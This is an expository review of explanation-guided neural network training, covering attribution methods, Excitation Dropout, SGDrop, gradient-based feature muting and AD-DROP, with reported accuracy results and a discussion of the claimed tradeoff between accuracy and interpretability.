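# Training Neural Networks on Their Own Explanations: Effects on Accuracy and the Tradeoff with Interpretability

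## Attribution maps, overfitting and the claimed tradeoff

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or relevance map, is a set of scores for how much each part of an input, or each neuron in a network, contributed to a prediction. For a photograph labelled "dog", it is usually a heat map over the pixels. Researchers first built these maps to inspect trained models. Explanation-guided training computes them during training and uses them to influence what the network learns. Its designers mostly hope to get both higher accuracy on new data and explanations that make more sense to people. An older view in statistics and machine learning is that there is a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability.

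### Training, overfitting and measures of success

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, joined by numerical weights. A network used as a classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Training aims to reduce a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct class. This loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Gradient descent computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over small batches of examples, usually for many passes, or epochs, through the training data.

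This procedure does not distinguish patterns that hold in the world from those that only happen to hold in the training set. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) explains that when data are limited, many of the relationships a large network learns come from sampling noise. They exist in the training data but not in test data, even when both come from the same source. This is overfitting, and the generalization gap measures it. A network that labels 99% of its training images correctly but only 85% of unseen ones has a gap of 14 percentage points.

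A network with a small gap can still rely on quirks of its training data, because in-distribution test data, which comes from the same source, can share them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, yet relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut. Similarly, if nearly every soccer ball in an image dataset lies on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, and only out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source, will expose the shortcut.

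Accuracy can also be misleading for detectors, because what they look for is often rare. Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 files, of which 100 contain malware, and flags 80 of the malicious files and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Its accuracy is about 95%, while a scanner that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 99%. The first scanner's true positive rate, the share of malicious files it catches, is 80%, and its false positive rate, the share of clean files it flags, is 5%.

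F1 combines the true positive rate, also called recall, with precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious. It is twice their product divided by their sum. Precision here is 80 out of 575, or 14%, and F1 is 0.24. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 clean files, the same scanner at the same threshold would score 0.86, so F1 figures are hard to compare between test sets with different proportions of malicious files.

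The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids that problem. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But AUC also includes performance at thresholds that no operator would accept. A detector with a high AUC can still miss most positives when its false positive rate must stay under 1%, so some researchers report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.

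### Computing an attribution map

Gradient descent uses a calculation of how the loss responds to each weight. The same method can calculate how a class score responds to each input or to each activation, which is the output of a neuron in an inner layer. One of the simplest attribution methods multiplies the gradient of the class score with respect to each activation by the activation itself. For example, if a layer has three features with values 3, 4 and 2 for one image, and the score for "dog" is 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − x₃, the features contribute 6, 2 and −2, which add up to a score of 6.

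| Feature | Activation | Gradient of the score | Gradient × activation | Negative values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| x₂ | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| x₃ | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The last column is the attribution map, which keeps only the positive products, as in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024). It marks x₁ as the most important feature. Deleting x₁ lowers the score from 6 to 0.

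In this linear case, the three products add up exactly to the score. In real networks, inputs interact, and the products may not add up to the score. For example, if the score is instead 2x₁ + x₂x₃, the same values give a score of 14. The gradients are 2, 2 and 4, and the products are 6, 8 and 8, which add up to 22 because the method counts the joint contribution of x₂ and x₃ twice. Attribution methods differ largely in how they handle such interactions and in how finely they resolve the input.

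Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a convolutional network, an image network whose layers produce grids of activations called feature maps. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the older image network VGG) but differs clearly from class to class.

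Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back towards the input one layer at a time. Under the basic rule in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), each neuron splits its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues point out that conserving the total does not by itself determine a unique map or guarantee a meaningful one.

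LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin) uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes altered copies of one input by deleting words or greying out patches of the image, and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order. In the example with the interaction, if the features are independent and average zero across the data, whichever of x₂ and x₃ comes second gets the whole 8. Averaging the two orders gives 4 to each, and the total is the correct 14. SHAP also measures contributions relative to a typical input, so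 a feature with a large weight in a linear model scores zero when its value is average.

These differences matter when a map is used in training. LIME needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network in 2016, which is too slow for training on a million images. Luengo and Herrera (2025) add in *X-SHIELD* that gradient descent cannot work through methods that see only inputs and outputs. Methods that run backwards through the network need far less computation, so most explanation-guided training uses Grad-CAM, relevance propagation or some version of gradient times activation.

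A small experiment by Bertoin and colleagues suggests a link between these maps and overfitting. They trained VGG11, a small member of the VGG family, on ten classes of photographs and drew Grad-CAM maps throughout. Early on, when accuracy was low and the generalization gap small, the maps covered whole foreground objects. As the gap widened, the maps shrank to minute details. But both changes happened over the same training run, and one need not have caused the other. A map may also narrow because the network has learned to use a detail that really does distinguish two classes. Testing whether narrow attention does harm requires an experiment that changes the attention directly.

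### Dropout and random occlusion

The guided interventions modify two older, unguided ones. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout, which omits a random half of the network's feature detectors on each training case. This is meant to prevent co-adaptation, where a detector becomes useful only in combination with several specific others.

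For each training example, the standard form of dropout described by Srivastava and colleagues keeps each neuron independently with probability p and sets the outputs of the rest to zero. A network with n neurons thus contains 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, all sharing the same weights. At test time, the network uses every neuron and multiplies their outgoing weights by p to keep the expected signal the same. If p is 0.5, a neuron with an output of 4 passes on an average of 2 during training, and halving its outgoing weights reproduces that average. Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to drop about 50% of hidden neurons and 20% of inputs.

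They report better results with dropout on every dataset they tried. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, error fell from 1.60% for a standard network to 1.35% with dropout, although the dropout network also had an extra layer and more neurons. Stronger evidence comes from a network with over 65 million parameters, trained on only 60,000 digits. A network of that size would normally overfit badly, but with dropout and a cap on the size of its weights, its error was 0.95%.

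Random occlusion does something similar to the image itself. Cutout (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) blanks a square patch at a random position in each training image. Random Erasing (Zhong and colleagues, 2017) covers a rectangle of random size, shape and position. *Relevance-driven Input Dropout* (Gururaj, Grüne and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which selects an image with some probability, draws an area S and an aspect ratio r at random, and covers a block √(S·r) high and √(S/r) wide. For an image 224 pixels square, an area of 10% and a ratio of 2 give a block about 100 pixels high and 50 wide. The label does not change, so the network has to recognize the object from what remains.

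Hiding input is harsher than dropout. Gururaj and colleagues note that information dropout removes at one neuron can still reach the output by another path, whereas a covered pixel is gone. They warn that hiding input at dropout's usual rate of 50% could leave too little signal to learn from.

Gururaj and colleagues mainly criticize both methods for choosing what to remove without considering which features the network relies on. A random block is as likely to cover a feature the network ignores as the one it has overfitted. If an attribution map can find the overfitted feature, removing the same amount should help more. But the feature with the highest score may simply be the most informative one, and a network that never sees it may learn badly. Because of this risk, Gururaj and colleagues keep some randomness in their own method.

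Determining which effect is larger requires comparing the guided method with a random control, which applies the same intervention, of the same size, in a randomly chosen place. If a guided method beats an untouched network, its whole gain may come from the removal itself rather than from using the map to choose the place.

### Where a map can enter training

Some training methods use attribution maps to choose which neurons or pixels to remove. Excitation Dropout uses each neuron's attribution score to set its chance of removal, and the relevance-driven method of Gururaj and colleagues covers a rectangle of the image centred on the highest-scoring pixel.

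The explanation can also be used in the loss. Ordinary training minimizes only the prediction error, while these methods add a second term that depends on the explanation. Luengo and Herrera use the attribution map to identify the least important features, hide them, and penalize the network if its behaviour changes.

Alternatively, the procedure can compare the map with a target map from outside the network that marks where the relevant evidence lies, such as a person's outline of the object. Zunino, Bargal and colleagues, in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, run such a check every fifth epoch. If the peak of the Grad-CAM map falls inside the outlined object, they reinforce the activations where the map is positive. If it falls outside, they suppress every activation outside the outline. This method needs annotations that most datasets lack, but unlike a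 map computed from the network alone, it adds information that the class labels do not contain.

### Two meanings of interpretability

Zunino and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the conventional view that explainability reduces accuracy. Whether it does challenge that view depends on which of two quite different senses of "interpretable" one uses.

Interpretability can mean that a model is simple enough to read, in which case the model is called inherently interpretable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) gives the example of a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, based only on age and number of past crimes. Anyone can work through the list by hand. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use and that draws on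 more than 130 factors.

The word can also describe a large network that nobody can read but whose attribution maps are good in some sense. A map may be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes, or it may only have good localization, meaning that it falls on the object people consider relevant. Zunino and colleagues call a model more explainable when its maps fall on the labelled object, which is localization. Their model, the fifty-layer ResNet-50, is still too large to read.

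Selvaraju and colleagues use "interpretable" in two senses within a page. They first say that accuracy typically trades off against simplicity or interpretability, with rule-based systems as the readable but inaccurate extreme. They then say that Grad-CAM avoids the tradeoff because it makes existing networks interpretable without altering them. But an unaltered network is as hard to read as before. Grad-CAM does avoid a narrower problem, the loss of accuracy from changing a network's architecture. An earlier method, Class Activation Mapping, required such a change, which raised the VGG-16 network's classification error on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from 30.38% to 33.40%. With Grad-CAM, the error stayed at 30.38%.

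### The tradeoff claim and Rudin's objection

The classic statement of the tradeoff, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Occam dilemma", concerns models that people can read. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) graded a single decision tree A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He gave a random forest, which takes a vote among perhaps a hundred trees, F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. His evidence was a comparison on ten datasets. The forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on a dataset of printed capital letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on one of diabetes patients. Breiman advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand the result, which is roughly the approach behind later attribution methods.

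DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the research agency of the US Defense Department, described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. A year later, Lundberg and Lee used the same tension to motivate SHAP.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. The argument is mainly about structured data, such as medical or criminal records, where each column already has a clear meaning. Rudin writes that when such data are properly preprocessed, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Rudin particularly criticizes a chart from the DARPA call that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, because the chart isn't based on data and its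 axes have no units. Rudin also doubts that it is fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference to interpretability.

Interpretability can also improve accuracy, as it did in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Readable models let the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than any choice of algorithm had.

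Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that whether a simple model can match a complex one depends on noise. When the outcome is partly random given the inputs, as with rearrest or illness, many different models do about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate when the label follows from the input, as with a photograph that either contains a chair or does not. Breiman's table fits this account only loosely. The forest brought almost no gain on the diabetes data, where both methods had high error, and a large gain on the letters. But it also cut error from 30.4% to 22.0% on a dataset of glass fragments, where error was also high.

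Most explanation-guided training deals with images and text, which fall on the complex side of Rudin's boundary, and it keeps the complex network. A gain in accuracy there does not refute Breiman, because the model is no easier to read. Designers of these methods cannot cite Rudin in support either, because Rudin also criticizes explanations of black boxes in the same 2018 paper. Part of that criticism concerns separate models built to mimic the original, so it applies more directly to LIME than to a gradient, which comes from the network itself. The criticism of saliency maps is harder to answer. Rudin shows two essentially identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute".

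## Dropping the neurons that an explanation marks as important

Ordinary dropout switches off neurons at random, while explanation-guided dropout switches off those that contributed most to the current prediction, so that the network has to use other neurons. Excitation Dropout (2018) makes a neuron more likely to be dropped the more it contributed. Saliency-Guided Dropout, or SGDrop (2024), always drops the top contributors, normally the top 1%.

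### Excitation Dropout

*Excitation Dropout* (Zunino, Bargal and colleagues, 2018) measures each neuron's contribution with an attribution method called Excitation Backprop. Like layer-wise relevance propagation, this method splits each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it. Each input's share is proportional to its activation times the weight of its connection, but inputs with negative weights get nothing. For example, suppose a neuron with a score of 0.6 has three inputs, with activations 2, 1 and 3 and weights 1, 4 and −2. The first two products are 2 and 4, so the first input gets 0.2, the second 0.4 and the third zero. The scores in a layer add up to 1, so each one is a neuron's share of the credit for the prediction.

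Training on a batch of images takes five steps:

1. The network processes the images as usual.
2. Excitation Backprop runs from the output back to the layer where dropout applies and gives every neuron its share.
3. The method converts the shares into probabilities and draws a separate mask for each image, which marks the neurons to drop.
4. The network runs again from that layer to the output, with the marked neurons set to zero.
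5. Gradient descent updates the weights, using the loss from this second run.

In a layer of N neurons, the probability p of keeping a neuron with share s is

p = 1 − (1 − P)(N − 1)s / [((1 − P)N − 1)s + P]

Here P is the base probability, which corresponds to the keep probability in ordinary dropout. Zunino and colleagues chose the formula so that a neuron with a share of 0 is always kept, a neuron with a share of 1 is always dropped, and when all N neurons have the same share, 1/N, each is kept with probability P. With N = 10 and P = 0.5, the formula becomes p = 1 − 4.5s/(4s + 0.5).

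| Share of the credit | Probability of dropping | Probability of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.09/0.58 ≈ 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.45/0.90 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.35/1.70 ≈ 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 4.5/4.5 = 1 | 0 |

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 60,000 tiny photographs each, in 10 and 100 classes, and on Caltech-256, about 31,000 photographs in 256 classes. For these image sets, they trained a small network from scratch, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 2,048 neurons. For UCF101, a set of 13,320 video clips of human actions, they started from larger networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five trained models, with both methods at a dropout rate of 50% and with each at the best of three rates (25%, 50% and 75%).

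| Dataset | Standard, 50% | Excitation, 50% | Gain | Standard, best rate | Excitation, best rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.13 | 81.94 | 1.81 | 81.19 | 81.94 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.36 | 52.04 | 1.68 | 51.64 | 53.23 | 1.59 |
| Caltech-256 | 28.73 | 35.77 | 7.04 | 32.51 | 36.81 | 4.30 |
| UCF101 (VGG16) | 71.93 | 73.23 | 1.30 | 72.92 | 73.56 | 0.64 |

Besides using attribution, Excitation Dropout draws a new mask for every image, whereas the standard dropout in these tests used one mask for a whole batch. Zunino and colleagues therefore also ran standard dropout with a separate random mask for each image. It did about as well as with a shared mask, so separate masks do not explain Excitation Dropout's gain.

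That control does not address how many active neurons each method drops. Many neurons in a trained layer output zero for a given image, so dropping them changes nothing. Standard dropout drops some of these inactive neurons, but Excitation Dropout assigns them no credit and never drops them. In the network trained with Excitation Dropout on CIFAR-100, an average of 943 of the layer's 2,048 neurons were active. If those 943 shared the credit equally, the formula would drop each with a probability of about 0.68, compared with 0.5 under standard dropout. Uneven shares would lower the average probability somewhat. Part of the gain may therefore come from dropping a larger number of active neurons, regardless of which ones.

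The results at different dropout rates partly fit this explanation. Standard dropout did best at 75% on all four datasets, and three of Excitation Dropout's four gains over it shrink considerably when standard dropout runs at that rate. Standard dropout might have improved further at higher rates, since 75% was the highest tested. Still, Excitation Dropout's worst result beat standard dropout's best on every dataset.

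Comparing the method with a simpler version, Activation Dropout, tests more directly whether attribution matters. Activation Dropout uses the same formula but replaces a neuron's share of the credit with its share of the layer's total activation, so it needs no backward pass. It reached 81.33% on CIFAR-10, 51.43% on CIFAR-100, 35.29% on Caltech-256 and 72.56% on UCF101. Using the neurons' contributions to the prediction instead of their activations added only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

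The method did make networks use more neurons. On CIFAR-100, the layer had 943 active neurons, compared with 453 under standard dropout, and the largest share of credit assigned to any one neuron was 0.005 instead of 0.011. These networks were also more robust when Zunino and colleagues removed neurons after training, which could help with compressing a model.

### How SGDrop works

Bertoin and colleagues designed SGDrop to counter the narrowing of attribution maps they had seen while training VGG11. They tracked the narrowing by measuring the share of the image where the map exceeds half its peak value. With SGDrop, this share stayed larger throughout training than in an ordinary network.

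The method treats a network as an encoder φ, which turns the image into a grid of features z, followed by a classifier ψ, which turns the features into class scores. The attribution map for the correct class c is

A(z, c) = ReLU(∇ψ_c(z) ⊙ z)

This formula multiplies the gradient, ∇ψ_c(z), by the activations element by element (⊙) and sets negative values to zero. Unlike Grad-CAM, SGDrop doesn't average the gradient over each feature map, so every activation gets its own score.

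SGDrop then sets the features with the top 1% of scores to zero, runs the classifier on the rest and computes the usual cross-entropy loss. VGG16 has about 25,000 feature values at this point, so the method removes about 250 of them. Unlike Excitation Dropout, which is random, SGDrop always removes the same features for a given network and image.

The map comes from a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of those of the network being trained. The copy changes more slowly, which makes the masks more stable. For ResNet50, using the copy raised SGDrop's gain over ordinary training from 0.3 to 2.6 points on Imagenette, the ten-class subset of ImageNet, and turned a 1.6-point loss into a 1.7-point gain on RSICD, a set of aerial scenes. VGG16 gained more than 13 points on both datasets even without the copy.

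### Accuracy by architecture

Bertoin and colleagues trained three convolutional networks for 80 epochs on five fairly small datasets: Imagenette, Imagewoof (another ten-class subset of ImageNet, made up of dog breeds) and three sets of aerial and satellite scenes. VGG16 is the oldest of the networks and ConvNeXt the newest. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Training | Imagenette | Imagewoof | RSICD | RESISC45 | PatternNet |
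|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 67.21 | 43.65 | 55.60 | 59.32 | 90.35 |
| | Dropout | 68.66 | 38.88 | 58.40 | 68.13 | 94.61 |
| | Excitation Dropout | 68.48 | 39.00 | 56.33 | 66.45 | 93.64 |
| | SGDrop | 81.00 | 59.56 | 75.94 | 84.60 | 98.53 |
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 74.96 | 45.76 | 69.35 | 78.28 | 98.52 |
| | Dropout | 74.08 | 45.86 | 67.64 | 77.87 | 98.56 |
| | Excitation Dropout | 74.10 | 48.16 | 70.02 | 78.34 | 98.38 |
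| | SGDrop | 77.54 | 53.63 | 71.06 | 82.75 | 98.58 |
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 55.08 | 24.64 | 49.04 | 67.89 | 95.96 |
| | Dropout | 55.36 | 24.64 | 55.08 | 71.68 | 96.98 |
| | Excitation Dropout | 62.47 | 26.91 | 54.94 | 73.22 | 96.90 |
| | SGDrop | 67.42 | 32.79 | 55.76 | 75.10 | 97.43 |

VGG16 gains up to 25 points over ordinary training on RESISC45, but the baselines are weak. Bertoin and colleagues only resized the images, without the random crops and flips that normally help a network trained on little data. They also tuned the methods unequally. According to the appendix, they raised the share of features that SGDrop removes to 5% or 10% for ConvNeXt, but kept dropout and Excitation Dropout at 50% everywhere. The comparison also has no control that removes a random 1% of the same features, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the map and how much from disturbing that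 particular layer.

Results were more modest on two datasets with smaller images. On CIFAR-10, SGDrop reached 81.57% accuracy, no better than ordinary dropout at 81.60%. On STL10, which has only 5,000 training images, it reached 68.25%, compared with 62.76% for dropout and 63.24% for ordinary training. SGDrop's features also transferred better than dropout's. When Bertoin and colleagues trained VGG16 on RESISC45, froze its features and retrained only the last layer on RSICD, accuracy was 70.35% with SGDrop and 65.69% with dropout.

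They also tested SGDrop on ImageNet and on Places365, a large collection of photographs of places, both with and without random crops and flips.

| Network | Training | ImageNet, no crops or flips | ImageNet, with crops and flips | Places365, no crops or flips | Places365, with crops and flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 39.46 | 63.60 | 37.68 | 47.18 |
| | Dropout | 47.35 | 64.57 | 42.98 | 47.94 |
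| | SGDrop | 58.80 | 66.97 | 46.35 | 54.62 |
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 67.84 | 74.19 | 46.81 | 54.73 |
| | Dropout | 68.70 | 74.00 | 46.20 | 54.57 |
| | SGDrop | 68.70 | 73.93 | 46.64 | 54.36 |

For VGG16, SGDrop's advantage over dropout falls from 11.5 points to 2.4 on ImageNet once training includes crops and flips, but grows from 3.4 to 6.7 points on Places365. SGDrop's better ImageNet accuracy with VGG16, 66.97%, is not high for this network. The VGG-16 that Selvaraju and colleagues used reached about 69.6% (an error of 30.38%) without guided dropout, although the training recipes may have differed. With ResNet50, SGDrop gained nothing over dropout on ImageNet, and with crops and flips it did very slightly worse than ordinary training on both datasets.

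Bertoin and colleagues leave open why ResNet50 benefits so little. One possible reason is that VGG16 feeds its 25,000 feature values directly into large fully connected layers, which can come to depend on individual values. ResNet50 first averages each feature map into a single number, and removing a few values barely changes an average. But ConvNeXt also averages its feature maps, and it gained more than ResNet50. It did, though, start from lower baselines on Imagenette and Imagewoof and have a larger share of its features removed.

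With ResNet50, two methods scored higher than SGDrop on RESISC45 and RSICD, although the paper describes SGDrop as consistently better than all its rivals. One was saliency guided training, which penalizes a network for changing its prediction when low-scoring features are removed. The other was SGQN, which also trains the network to predict an attribution map. On RESISC45, they scored 83.65% and 84.40%, compared with 82.75% for SGDrop. Their lead on RSICD was slight.

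### Wider maps, and the cost of removing too much

SGDrop widened the maps. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the area above half of the peak value covered 14% of the image on average, compared with 1% after ordinary training and 2% with dropout. Bertoin and colleagues also drew a box around this area and counted a hit when it overlapped sufficiently with the labelled box around the object. The hit rate was 83% with SGDrop, 39% with dropout and 32% with ordinary training. A score for agreement with human explanations rose less, from 0.23 to 0.33. Wider maps are not necessarily better explanations, but SGDrop did change the maps as intended.

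As the maps widened, the share of active neurons in the last convolutional layer rose from 9% to 58%, but the share across the whole network hardly changed (40% and 39%). ResNet50's results on ImageNet suggest that this kind of intervention does not always raise accuracy. Bertoin and colleagues did not report map widths for ResNet50, so the evidence linking width to accuracy comes mainly from VGG.

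VGG16 failed abruptly when SGDrop removed too many of its most informative features. On Imagenette, accuracy was 81.0% with 1% of features removed, 78.6% with 2.5%, and 9.75% with 5%, which is about chance for ten classes. (Judging by the paper's main results, its table for this test seems to swap the names of the two datasets.) On RSICD, removing 5% gave an average accuracy of 18% with a standard deviation of 25 points, so some runs probably learned while others failed completely. ResNet50 was much more tolerant, losing only about three points on Imagenette with 20% removed.

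VGG16 could cope with dropping 10% of neurons if the share rose gradually from 1% during training. This schedule gave slightly better results than a fixed 1% on four of the five small datasets, but was 3.6 points worse on Imagewoof. For ConvNeXt, the schedule was worse than the fixed share on four of the five. The right share therefore depends on the network and the data, so anyone using the method has to search for it.

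Both methods add computation during training and none afterwards. SGDrop increased the time per batch by a quarter to a third, because it needs an extra backward pass through part of the network. For Excitation Dropout, Zunino and colleagues measured an increase of about 24%.

### A second look at Excitation Dropout

In the SGDrop experiments, a different team also tested Excitation Dropout. Across five small datasets and three networks, plus CIFAR-10 and STL10, it did worse than ordinary dropout in 8 of 17 comparisons. Two of its nine wins were by 0.12 points or less. With VGG16, where Zunino and colleagues had reported a gain, it did worse on four datasets and better by only 0.12 points on the fifth. The main exception was ConvNeXt on Imagenette, where it gained 7.1 points.

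The closest comparison is on CIFAR-10, where Bertoin and colleagues used the same small network as the original paper. They got 81.29% with Excitation Dropout, fairly close to the original 81.94%, but 81.60% with standard dropout, up from 80.13% in the original. Excitation Dropout's advantage disappeared mostly because the baseline improved. There was already a hint of this in the original paper, where standard dropout reached 81.19% at a rate of 75%.

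The rerun also has weaknesses. The researchers who ran it had designed a competing method, and they kept Excitation Dropout at a single rate of 50% and averaged three runs instead of five. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. The rerun still shows that the gains in the original paper depend heavily on the setup, though it doesn't show that Excitation Dropout is useless.

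### Muting features with high gradients

A closely related method, Representation Self-Challenging, had a similar history. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* to help networks work on out-of-distribution images. The method computes the gradient of the correct class score with respect to the last convolutional features and ranks the features by that gradient alone, without multiplying by the activation. It then sets the highest-ranked features to zero and trains on the rest. The final version sets a third of the features to zero in only a third of the images in each batch, so the network still trains on plenty of intact images.

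They tested it mainly on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A network trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. Unlike the SGDrop paper, this one includes a random control. Average accuracy for ResNet18, a small network, was as follows:

| Features muted during training | Accuracy on PACS (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.94 |
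| Random | 81.22 |
| Highest activation | 82.91 |
| Highest gradient | 85.15 |

Random muting accounts for 1.3 of the 5.2 points gained, and choosing what to mute by gradient adds the other 3.9. About half of the gain comes from sketches, where accuracy rose from 70.59% to 80.85%. On ImageNet, the method raised ResNet50's accuracy from 76.13% to 77.18%, but the baseline came from PyTorch's published models, and it isn't clear whether it received the same 80 epochs of further training.

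Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They multiply a standard upper bound on the generalization gap by 2ξ + 1, where ξ limits how much the loss changes when the top features are muted. Training on muted features should make ξ smaller and the bound tighter. However, the proof treats the features as fixed and assumes a single rule works in every domain, which leaves out much of what a deep network learns.

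The gains mostly disappeared in DomainBed, a benchmark that runs many such methods under the same conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced the benchmark and found that no method beat plain training by more than one point on average. In results from *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023), Representation Self-Challenging averaged 62.7% over five datasets, compared with 63.3% for plain training. On PACS with ResNet50, it scored 85.2% and plain training scored 85.5%, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported 87.83% and 83.29%. The testing procedures differ, but a stronger baseline again removed much of the apparent advantage.

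*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) used DomainBed's default settings and found a gain of 0.7 points on PACS and a loss of 0.4 on VLCS, which combines photographs from four older datasets. Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, reported more encouraging results with DivCAM, which builds on the same idea but uses class activation maps to steer the network towards diverse features. DivCAM matched or exceeded the best methods of the time on some DomainBed datasets.

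### Transformers

Convolutional networks are no longer the standard choice for many tasks, so it matters whether guided dropout also works for transformers. For each word or image patch, a transformer calculates attention weights that determine how much information to take from every other one. Bertoin and colleagues give three reasons for leaving transformers out. They found less narrowing of attention in early experiments with a vision transformer, attribution methods are less reliable for this architecture, and transformers do worse than convolutional networks when data are limited.

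Their results only partly support the last reason. On Imagenette, the best of four vision transformers reached 61.11%, below VGG16 and ResNet50 but above ConvNeXt, which is convolutional. On RESISC45, one of the transformers scored 74.44%, well above an ordinary VGG16 at 59.32%.

As an alternative, they point to earlier work on language models, *AD-DROP* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which applies guided dropout to the attention weights of the transformers BERT and RoBERTa during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a specific task. The method runs the model once and scores each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class score with respect to that weight. For each word, it then removes a random portion of the highest-scoring weights before a second run, which provides the loss. To keep the model from losing too much information, it alternates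 between epochs of ordinary fine-tuning and epochs with removal.

It also uses the predicted class to compute the scores, whereas SGDrop uses the correct class. Yang and colleagues argue that if a prediction is wrong, removing the evidence behind it may help correct the error. Using the correct class instead lowered results on every task where they tried it.

A preliminary experiment supports the basic idea. Removing low-scoring attention weights made RoBERTa fit the training data of a small paraphrase dataset quickly but do badly on held-out data. Removing high-scoring weights slowed the fitting and reduced overfitting, while random removal helped only slightly. On eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, the full method raised BERT's average score by 1.98 points on the development sets and 0.87 on the test sets. For RoBERTa, the gains were 1.29 and 0.62.

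Yang and colleagues repeated the training on four small tasks but chose the weights to remove at random. This comparison is less favorable to the method. The scores below are from the development sets.

| Model | Removal | CoLA | STS-B | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 60.3 | 89.9 | 85.1 | 70.8 |
| | Random | 62.1 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 74.7 |
| | By attribution | 64.6 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 75.1 |
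| RoBERTa | None | 64.8 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 79.4 |
| | Random | 66.5 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 82.0 |
| | By attribution | 66.8 | 91.4 | 92.2 | 84.1 |

Averaged over the four tasks, random removal achieved about 70% of the gain for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa. On several tasks, the remaining difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs, which was about one point for MRPC and RTE. Attribution seems to matter most for BERT on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, and for RoBERTa on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

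Choosing the largest attention weights for removal, which requires no gradients, did slightly better than choosing at random for BERT and about the same for RoBERTa. *AttentionDrop* (2025) proposes a similar method. For each word or patch, it takes the k highest attention scores and randomly sets some of them to zero before the model converts the scores into weights. This only reduces the attention, because a score of zero still produces a positive weight. With scores of 4, 1 and −1, the first position gets about 95% of the attention, and it still gets 24% after its score is set to zero. AD-DROP replaces the score with minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly zero.

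Attribution also adds more time here than in the image networks. On the four small tasks, AD-DROP with gradients took between 2 and 4.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while the random version took at most 1.42 times as long.

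## Hiding the parts of the input that an explanation selects

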